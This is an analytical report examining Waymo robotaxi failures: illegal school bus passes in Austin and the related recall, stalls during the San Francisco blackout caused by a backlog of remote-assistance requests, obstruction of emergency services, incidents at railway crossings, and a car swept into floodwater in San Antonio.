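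The district also counted every illegal pass, while the recall covers only cars that stopped or slowed and then went on too soon. Koopman says many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down, and that at least one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. He concludes that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos. The explanation may well fit only some of them, in which case Waymo described one fault accurately and left the rest unexplained. The remedy included unspecified "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so Waymo presumably knew there was more to improve.

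Koopman's objection about the cars that did stop is harder to answer. He says that if they were trying to get out of the bus's way, one would expect them to move in a way that cleared its path, and they generally didn't. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered a different explanation in Ekbatani (2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. He said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. On video from the bus cameras, a car that stopped, checked for traffic and went would look much the same as one that stopped and then moved to get out of the bus's way. Waymo's logs could show which happened.

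### The violations after the fix

In its letter, the district complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. One of the five cars drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the hotfix until 17 November, and the latest of the five violations was on 14 November, so some or all of those cars may have been running the old software. The five violations are therefore weak evidence against the hotfix, but better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early.

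This explanation cannot account for a violation on 1 December, because every car had the hotfix by then. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it.

The December recall put no new software on the cars, because the remedy in the recall report is the November hotfix. The later violations therefore show that this one remedy was incomplete, although some accounts, including Koopman's, count the recall as a second repair that also failed.

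In early December, the district let Waymo test two cars in a parking lot for four hours with seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo said the purpose was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was also looking at how well its cars recognised a bus's signals, which is separate from how they ranked their priorities. Ekbatani reports that, according to Hafezizadeh, two or three more violations followed the tests.

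By mid-January, the district had counted 24 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Five came in the two months after the hotfix was complete, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. School holidays account for part of the drop. The figures are still consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", but there are too few cases to settle it. The district, however, had asked for a guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

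### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best-documented violation happened at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin had stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car in the left of two eastbound through-lanes was the first vehicle to stop.

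Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt.

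The recalled fault does not explain this violation, because nothing in NTSB's account suggests that the Waymo was trying to get out of the bus's way. The car stopped correctly, then apparently could not confirm that the signals were active, and the agent gave it the wrong answer. Under the labels used here, this is a recovery failure, because the attempt to resolve the car's uncertainty created the danger. The hotfix could not have prevented it by changing priorities alone, because once the agent answered "No", the car no longer had a rule to prioritise.

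Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to query the agent. NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that one caused the other. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, incorrectly attributed a finding of human error to NTSB in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). NTSB's preliminary report establishes what the agent answered, but not why. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, for instance, or may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the signals were off.

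Although the ADS can reject an agent's answer, this car's question was about something the ADS was unsure of, so it depended largely on the agent being right. An agent who wrongly says that the signals are on delays the car by perhaps a minute, but one who wrongly says they are off may send it into the path of a child. One response would be to require a second agent to confirm every "No". Suppose agents received questions about 1,000 buses with active signals a week and wrongly answered "No" once in 200 times. That would lead to five illegal passes a week. Adding a second agent whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce this to about one every 40 weeks. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. A simpler rule would be for the car to wait until the bus moves.

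Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the criteria that either the ADS or remote assistance used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus.

### What the federal agencies found later

NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026. It covers the 12 January violation and similar ones in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agency then added a 25 March violation, in which a Waymo passed a bus that was loading children, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). By September 2026, NTSB had not published a probable cause for any of them.

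In November 2026, NHTSA closed its own evaluation and replaced it with a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports the agency's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The query is also meant to determine what caused those later incidents. Opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy defective.

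Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that "most" is hard to interpret because the total is hidden. In Austin, most of the known violations came earlier, with 19 before the hotfix was complete and only a handful since. NHTSA must therefore have counted many incidents that Austin's published figures leave out, whether from other cities or from Waymo's own records. A majority after the hotfix does not mean that the cars got worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix was complete, while NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period. But that majority does undermine any claim that the hotfix solved the problem.

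Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is stronger evidence in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras, than elsewhere, because a citation requires somebody to record the car and report it. The first event in Waymo's own recall report did not lead to a citation.

### Waymo's defence

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports the response of Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña. He said that the cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the events in question had involved a collision, and that Waymo was confident its safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

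Human drivers in Austin do set a low standard, and the five on East Oltorf Street were not unusual. The district had 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it installed cameras in 2024, and it still has a little over 7,000.

Koopman nevertheless estimates that Waymo did about ten times worse than human drivers. He divides 24 violations by the roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin, which gives 12 per cent, and puts the share of human drivers caught passing a school bus at about 1 per cent. He acknowledges that the comparison is rough. Robotaxis drive all day, so they cover more miles than private cars. By NHTSA's figures, Waymo's fleet of about 2,000 cars drove two million miles a week in October 2025, or 1,000 miles per car, while a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for distance cuts the ratio from 12 to about 3. But Koopman's figure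 for Waymo covers only five months, while the 7,000 passes by all drivers appear to cover a year, and adjusting for that difference would raise the ratio again.

The right comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met one, but the company has not published a rate to support Peña's claim. Peña said only "thousands," so any rate is a guess. If the fleet met 5,000 stopped buses a week and the 200 cars in Austin met their share, about 330, then 1.5 violations a week would be one in every 220 encounters. At that rate, Waymo could truthfully say almost all its encounters were safe, and the district could still expect a violation nearly every week.

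The lack of collisions is reassuring but limited evidence. Waymo argues in the recall report that its pedestrian detection was working normally while its cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but a car can detect a child immediately and still be too close to stop. On the day NTSB opened its investigation, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The company said that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. That collision did not appear to involve a school bus, but the law makes drivers wait for stopped school buses because a bus can hide a child at least as well as an SUV can.

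### The request to stop at school hours

Austin ISD had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," Sneed said, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

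The requested pause would have heavily restricted Waymo's service, since it covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Koopman supports a pause and argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its ODD once it knew that its cars were handling them wrongly. He also lists narrower options. Waymo could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times, used the district's bus-tracking app, put safety drivers in cars that operated near buses, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The last option would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a broken-down or parked bus, an obstruction of the kind Waymo's software was meant to avoid. That would have been a minor drawback for an interim remedy, and the strongest criticism of Waymo is that it publicly offered no such remedy.

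Koopman and Waymo also disagree about how to judge safety. Waymo points to its overall record, saying its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. A reader of Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asked whether cars that do worse in rare cases are worth accepting if they save many lives overall. They might be if those were the only choices, but Waymo could have kept most of the benefit of its service while restricting its cars around school buses.

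Pickford also said that about 98 per cent of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo received 24 violations. The comparison is a little unfair, because the same software was driving about 200 cars, but it shows why fines did not work here. A fine can make a person drive more carefully, but a robotaxi fleet changes its behaviour only when engineers find the cause and install a correction.

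### Is a school bus an edge case?

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September event that led to the federal investigation an "edge case" for a robotaxi, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

Waymo's cars regularly encounter stopped school buses. If the company's "thousands" of weekly encounters meant only 2,000, its cars would have met one for every 200 of their roughly 400,000 weekly rides, whereas the edge cases in the first section's example occurred once in a million trips. Waymo had also anticipated these encounters and written software specifically for school buses, and the fault that led to the recall was partly in that software.

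Mawakana's description is easier to defend for the specific situation in Atlanta. The car approached from a side street at a right angle to the bus, on the side where children were getting off, and had to turn across the front of the bus to continue. Few encounters with school buses are like that. But the violation on East Oltorf Street happened on a straight, dry city road in daylight, with the bus directly in view.

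Koopman describes school buses as "comparatively rare situations with comparatively unique driving behavior rules". He suspects that end-to-end systems may handle them poorly, though he does not claim to know that this caused the violations. Stopped school buses make up a tiny share of driving time, and a stop sign that folds out of a vehicle means something different from one on a post. Software that learns from examples could therefore make mistakes around school buses even though a large fleet encounters thousands of them.

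Stopped school buses call for extra testing. They are too common to be fairly called an "edge case", meaning a situation that a developer could not reasonably have expected to test, even though the failure was rare, at perhaps one encounter in a few hundred. Before putting each new release on the road, Waymo could have run it through a large set of recorded and simulated school bus stops and checked whether each car stayed stopped until the bus's lights went off.

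## Cars that stop and wait for help: the San Francisco blackout and other stalls

Waymo's cars put children at risk in Austin by driving on when they should have stayed stopped, but stopping can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes and waited for remote assistants, who were receiving far more questions than usual. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

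Waymo's software could recognise a dead traffic signal and had a sensible rule for handling it. Most of the trouble during the blackout came from how the cars then requested help, so this was mainly a recovery failure.

### Why a car asked for help at a dark signal

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car waits for the answer so that it does not enter the intersection by mistake.

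This check makes sense on an ordinary day. If the software detects no light, the signal may be dead, or the software may have missed a working one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one signal in 10,000 is dead and the software misses a working light once in 10,000 junctions. The two explanations are about equally likely, and a car that treats a working signal as dead could run a red light. In a blackout that has put out half the signals in a district, a dead signal is about 10,000 times more likely than a missed one. Asking the assistant is then almost pointless, but the software can only take that into account if it has information about the blackout.

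According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they were effective in smaller outages. Waymo had kept them as its fleet grew.

### The evening of 20 December

The first traffic signals failed at about noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the next few hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. The cars' requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and answers slowed down. Waymo has not explained the timing. The sun sets at about that time in San Francisco in late December, so unlit junctions may have become harder for the software to interpret, but heavier traffic or a wider outage could also explain the surge.

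Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called a Waymo chief executive that day to ask that the cars be removed immediately, according to an article carried by Lightsource. Waymo attributed the suspension to conditions on the streets and did not mention the call in its filing, so it is unclear how much the mayor's request influenced the decision.

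| Waymo's count for 20 December | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cars that operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Dark signals crossed during the day | More than 7,000 |
| Stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 p.m. | 1,593 |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Over 96 per cent |

The third figure, 1,593, counts stops but has been reported as a count of cars. The CPUC defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so the average was about two stops per car.

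Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. Waymo said that its count may include cars held up by congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and argued that the total therefore does not indicate its effect on traffic. That is a fair objection to using the number of stops alone, but each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and the true figure could be many times higher.

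The CPUC had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its filing. When city supervisors asked at a hearing on 2 March how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the company also declined to say, according to SFCTA. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January Waymo treated even the number of stops as confidential, though the company later chose to release it. The state now requires data on such stops, which it did not in 2023 when Cruise's cars were blocking streets, but Waymo still claims that the figures in its quarterly reports are confidential.

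### How the backlog formed

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a help desk can fall behind. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each answer takes one minute, so together they can give 20 answers a minute. If an average of 10 requests arrive each minute at random times, half the assistants are free on average, and fewer than one in 200 requests has to wait.

Now suppose 40 requests arrive each minute. The assistants still answer 20, so the queue grows by 20 a minute.

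| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 30 minutes |

A fourfold rise in demand has lengthened the wait from almost nothing to half an hour. If demand then drops back to 10 requests a minute, the assistants can shorten the queue by only 10 requests a minute and need another hour to clear it. In reality, a waiting car would not keep sending new requests, so the queue could not grow much beyond the number of cars, but by then most of the fleet would be standing still.

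Ordinary days give little warning of this. When requests come from unrelated problems, such as a double-parked van on one street and oddly placed cones on another, they rarely arrive together. If they were fully independent, a help desk that averages 10 requests a minute would receive 40 or more in a single minute about once in two and a half million years. A blackout can easily cause such a surge because it gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Staffing that looks generous on every normal day may be far too low during a blackout.

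Stopped cars can also block one another. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found this happening to some robotaxis in images of the blackout. Staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. If five Waymos are stopped in a line, answering the fifth car's request achieves nothing until the first four have moved, so handling requests in the order they arrived can waste staff time when they are busiest.

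### How many assistants, and where

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, about 70 assistants are on duty at any one time. KQED gives the same number as the company's total, which would mean far fewer on duty, but the letter is the better source. Waymo may have had a different number on duty in December. If half of the 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 assistants would have had about six cars each, not counting requests from other cities.

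Some of these assistants work in the Philippines and others in the United States. At the March hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, replied that the assistants' location had "no implications" for the outage and that the company could add more as demand rose.

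Jain is probably right that location was not the main problem, since having too few assistants causes a backlog wherever they work. His second point is less convincing, because any extra staff Waymo could call on that evening did not prevent long delays, and the company suspended its service within an hour of the surge. Waymo did not tell the supervisors how many assistants it had added since, or when it would have more capacity.

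### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars more information about power cuts. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which should let cars cross dark junctions there with fewer requests for confirmation. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company told the city that it had trained its emergency hotline staff further and introduced a triage system.

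Reducing the number of requests works better than hiring alone. In the invented example, a blackout marker that prevented three out of four requests would cut them from 40 a minute to 10, which the original 20 assistants could handle. Doubling the staff to 40 would only match the surge, with no spare capacity for busier minutes.

The marker works only for power cuts, and somebody has to apply it early and to the right streets. Police directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's junctions during the blackout, so a car that crosses more decisively must also recognise when it should not treat a junction as an ordinary four-way stop. According to SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello*, which cites Reuters, Waymo later issued a recall over how its cars respond to emergency workers' directions at junctions, after a collision elsewhere in which the officer directing the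 car had been temporarily hidden from view. The company finished the recall's software update on 6 November 2026.

Remote agents need to answer correctly as well as quickly. About three weeks after the blackout, the Waymo in Austin drove past a stopped school bus because a remote agent gave it the wrong answer.

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. It also opposed any required response time for passenger support staff, arguing that staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its cars become able to solve more problems without help. A fixed ratio of staff to cars could quickly become outdated, but a rule could instead require a company to show that it can handle a sudden surge, which Waymo's good performance on normal days does not show.

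### Other shared causes: a crowded network and a fireworks jam

Ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach in August 2023. Cruise said a music festival had overloaded the wireless network. If so, the cars could not reach assistants reliably, even if assistants were available, and adding staff would not have helped.

Lost connections may also have contributed to the stalls during the blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo blamed the volume of requests for help and did not mention lost connections. Most of the stops ended with the car driving on, which suggests that any loss of contact with the assistants was temporary.

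On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported around a dozen stuck cars, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported dozens. SlashGear blamed traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures for leaving the cars with nowhere to go. Some stood for so long that their batteries ran out. No injuries were reported, though one Waymo caught fire after driving over fireworks.

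An electric car near the end of its shift cannot wait in a jam indefinitely, because its computers, sensors and air conditioning use power even when it is stationary. In a hypothetical case where they draw 3 kilowatts and the car has 8 kilowatt-hours left, the battery will be empty in less than three hours. After that, a remote assistant's advice cannot get the car moving. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes cars that stopped in the road and made the jam worse, and a recovery crew or tow truck had to get through the same traffic to reach them.

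| Stall | What the cars had in common | What ran short | Would more remote staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, August 2023 | An overloaded wireless network, by Cruise's account | Connection | Probably not |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Dark signals over a large area | Assistants' time | Yes, though fewer questions would have helped more |
| Waymo, July 2026 | Crowds and closed roads | Room to move, then battery charge | Only by rerouting cars before they were boxed in |

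Earlier notice of closures, or a rule that sends cars with low batteries away from large events, might have prevented the July stall. The blackout marker would not have prevented it. SlashGear reported that Waymo was working on its operations during major traffic disruptions but did not describe a specific change.

Flooding caused San Francisco's next large disruption. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November 2026 after some of its cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked junctions.

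### Who moves a stuck car

If remote assistance cannot get a stopped car moving, Waymo sends its own roadside staff or a tow truck. A police officer or firefighter can also switch the car to manual control and drive it away.

A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that during the blackout, roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals. Waymo noted that the retrievals included cars parked out of the way of traffic, so the number does not show how many were blocking a street.

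First responders were moving Waymo's cars well before then. SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie’s Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025) describes two that got stuck in the crowded streets around the mayor's celebration in January 2025. One had stopped behind two double-parked limousines and was blocking a city bus, whose passengers had to get out. Somebody who appeared to be a police officer drove that car away. An officer climbed into the other car and studied the dashboard, and colleagues asked if he was sure he could drive it.

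Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the supervisors that firefighters could ask Waymo to move a car remotely, but that they could not always get through and that assistants were sometimes unable to move it. Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's crews had to move too many cars. According to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*, a company spokesperson said that Waymo had added the option to move its cars manually at first responders' request, but did not intend it as the usual solution and wanted the cars to move out of the way by themselves whenever possible.

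Waymo was also hard to reach by phone during the blackout. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, Carroll said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo acknowledged at the hearing that the surge that delayed answers to the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Hotline staff with no other duties during a surge would reduce that risk.

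Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required such a hotline to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The longest wait in December was more than 100 times that. The July fireworks were three days after the requirement took effect, but reports of that evening do not include Waymo's hotline response times.

### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services during the blackout, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

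Waymo had told the CPUC in January that it could not speculate about first responders' experience, but that it knew of two cars first responders had moved. Its logs would show where each car stopped, but not necessarily which emergency vehicle was trying to get past, which is one reason the city's records are important. SFCTA does not specify how much of the ambulance's 40-minute delay was due to the Waymo rather than general gridlock.

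The fire department had already raised the same concern. In the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), officials pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute and asked that driverless cars respond to firefighters' directions immediately. At that rate, a fire could quadruple in size in the two minutes before a stopped car counts as a stoppage event. The CPUC's measure helps find stuck cars, but a stop too short to be counted could still do serious harm.

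On 1 March 2026, the day before San Francisco's hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, KQED reported. A single car in the wrong place was enough to do this, without a backlog like San Francisco's. A shooting can bring many emergency vehicles to a few streets within minutes, and a robotaxi that stops to let one pass may block another.

Officials from both cities later complained to NHTSA in a private meeting that Waymo's cars sometimes froze at emergency scenes, blocked stations and ignored hand signals, according to a summary by AI Directory. Making the cars less willing to stop wouldn't be enough, because they also sometimes keep going when they shouldn't. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026 one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway.

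San Francisco's emergency and fire departments recommended the more practical measure of feeding their "avoid the area" notices directly into Waymo's software. This would keep most cars away from a scene before they had to interpret flashing lights, hoses and hand signals. It would not help cars that were already there, and a notice issued several minutes into an emergency could come too late. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the supervisors that he could not commit to the idea at the hearing.

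An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could cut power and phone service, close roads and injure people all at once. Axios warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could then block emergency crews. Waymo's decision to call cars back to its depots would help little if the depots had also lost power, as some of its facilities had by mid-afternoon on 20 December. Cars would need a way to get off main roads and park themselves without waiting for a person to respond.

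### Stopped at or on railway tracks

On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped between the crossing arm and the tracks at a railway crossing as a train approached. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports the explanation Waymo gave the local station KXAN. The warning lights had just begun to flash, and the software calculated that braking hard enough to stop before the arm might cause a rear-end collision. The car therefore stopped beyond the arm, more than 2.5 metres from the tracks.

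This explanation is plausible. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 30 metres to stop if it brakes fairly gently, at 3 m/s², and about 13 metres at 7 m/s². If the lights come on when it is 20 metres from the arm, it can stop in time only by braking hard. But a train is wider than its tracks, so the gap between car and train was smaller than 2.5 metres, and a hard stop is usually preferable to waiting beside a moving train. Waymo said that its cars had used similar crossings more than 300 times without a problem. One such stop in about 300 crossings would be a worrying rate, though a single event isn't enough to establish a rate. Waymo sensibly stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing.

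In November 2026, a Waymo in San Diego stopped on the trolley tracks at the County Center/Little Italy station, and the crossing gates came down around it. The car then reversed through a gate to get clear. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) and SicurAUTO.it date this to 16 November, while Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* gives 17 November. The 16th is more likely because KPBS relied on the transit agency.

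Breaking the gate was probably the right choice by then. Waymo had spent two years teaching its cars to avoid gates, but a rule against ever touching one would have left this car in front of a trolley. The more serious mistake was being on the tracks without a clear way off. Asianet Newsable reports that the car had apparently taken a wrong turn, and SicurAUTO.it suggests it drove onto the tracks without confirming it could clear them. Neither account was confirmed, as the transit agency was still investigating and Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the incident.

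The car may have had passengers shortly before it reversed. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* relays a report by the local station CBS8, in which a security guard said two people had got out when they saw the gates coming down. Waymo generally tells passengers in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seatbelts on, but they may use their own judgement and leave. Staying inside is bad advice on a railway track, although it is reasonable in a traffic lane, where stepping out can be dangerous.

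A passenger in Phoenix also jumped out of a Waymo in January 2026, when it drove along a light-rail track. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* reports that the car then continued down the track near another train. The rail operator kept service running by having trains traveling in opposite directions exchange passengers and turn back, and it resolved the disruption in under 15 minutes. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, noted that there was construction nearby and that the light-rail line had reached that spot within the previous year. An outdated map could have contributed, but Waymo did not give a cause.

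## The Waymo car that drove into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, and the current swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt. The car kept going when it should have stopped, although its software had already detected the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars had failed in the opposite way, by stopping at junctions they could have crossed.

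The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026) places the flooded road near Salado Creek. The recall report, which is the better source, dates the event to 20 April, while FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* gives 21 April.

### A wrong response after detection

In its two-sentence account in the recall report, Waymo says the car came to an impassable flooded stretch, where it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to drive through.

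This was therefore not a simple detection failure, but Waymo left the space for the cause blank. The software may have classified the water as probably shallow enough, which would be an interpretation failure. Or it may have rated the danger as serious and still ranked driving on above stopping, which would be a priority failure. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to a decision system with no "hard-stop condition" for water. Nothing in the recall report supports this, and a Waymo in Austin stopped at water about two weeks later, so the software could evidently stop for water on at least some roads.

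The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, almost the whole fleet, which a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* put at about 3,800. It includes systems produced since March 2022. Waymo traced its school bus fault to one software release but did not identify one for the flooding fault, so its cars may have had this weakness for years before one encountered a deep enough flood. The news report also called the April event the second recent case of a Waymo struggling with flooding in San Antonio.

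On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Sources differ on the filing date. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives 30 April, an NHTSA letter gives 1 May, and the published recall report has a submission date of 6 May.

### Why water depth is hard to judge

Slowing down is a sensible response to a shallow puddle because it helps the tyres keep their grip. It does much less against deep water, which can lift a car at any speed. Take a car that weighs 2,000 kilograms and has an underside of 8 square metres, 15 centimetres above the road. As long as the car keeps the water out, the load on its tyres in water *d* metres deep is

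2,000 − 1,000 × 8 × (*d* − 0.15) kilograms.

In 30 centimetres of water, the load falls to 800 kilograms, and in 40 centimetres it falls to zero and the car floats. These figures are invented, but they show that a 10-centimetre error in judging depth can be the difference between some grip and none.

Lidar can detect standing water more easily than it can measure its depth. A pulse from a sensor two metres above the road reaches water 30 metres ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees. At that angle, by the standard equations for reflection, smooth water reflects about two thirds of the light away from the car. The rest enters the water, and any light that bounces back off the submerged road loses a similar share on its way out. The sensor therefore receives at most about a ninth of the light that a dry road would return, and the water absorbs much of that. Mud can reflect some light from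 just below the surface, but this does not show how deep the water is. A patch of road with few lidar returns may be water, but a puddle and a deep flood can look much the same.

A camera pointed at the same spot mostly picks up a reflection of the sky and nearby buildings. Waymo (2022) listed reflections from wet roads among the ways weather affects its driving system, and noted that rain can also alter sensor data.

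A car could also estimate depth without seeing through the water. Still water is level, so if a map includes the height of the road, the software can calculate the greatest depth by subtracting the road's height at its lowest point from its height at the water's edge. If a road slopes down steadily at 4 per cent and the water begins 10 metres before the lowest point, the water is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 metres deep at that point. An error of 2.5 metres in locating the edge would change the result by 10 centimetres. This method is less reliable in fast-moving water, which may not be level and may have washed away part of the road. Waymo has not said whether its cars use it.

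### The risk of stopping in a fast lane

Stopping before the water would have kept the car out of the creek, but a stationary car in a 40 mph lane is also a hazard. A driver approaching from behind at that speed covers about 27 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road takes another 40 metres, so a driver who notices the stopped car from less than 67 metres away may hit it, and heavy rain makes drivers more likely to notice it late.

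This might explain why a developer would treat water differently on faster roads, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has said this is why the San Antonio car drove on. Waymo did cite the risk of a rear-end collision after one of its cars stopped beyond a railway crossing arm in Austin the month before.

A car that slows down early has better options than stopping in the lane. It can turn off before the water, pull onto a shoulder, or stop gradually with its hazard lights on. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He supports this with the San Francisco blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Such a minimum matters just as much on a flooded road, where the nearest place to stop may be in the water.

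### Keeping cars away from floods

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Every affected car had these restrictions by 20 April, before the recall was public.

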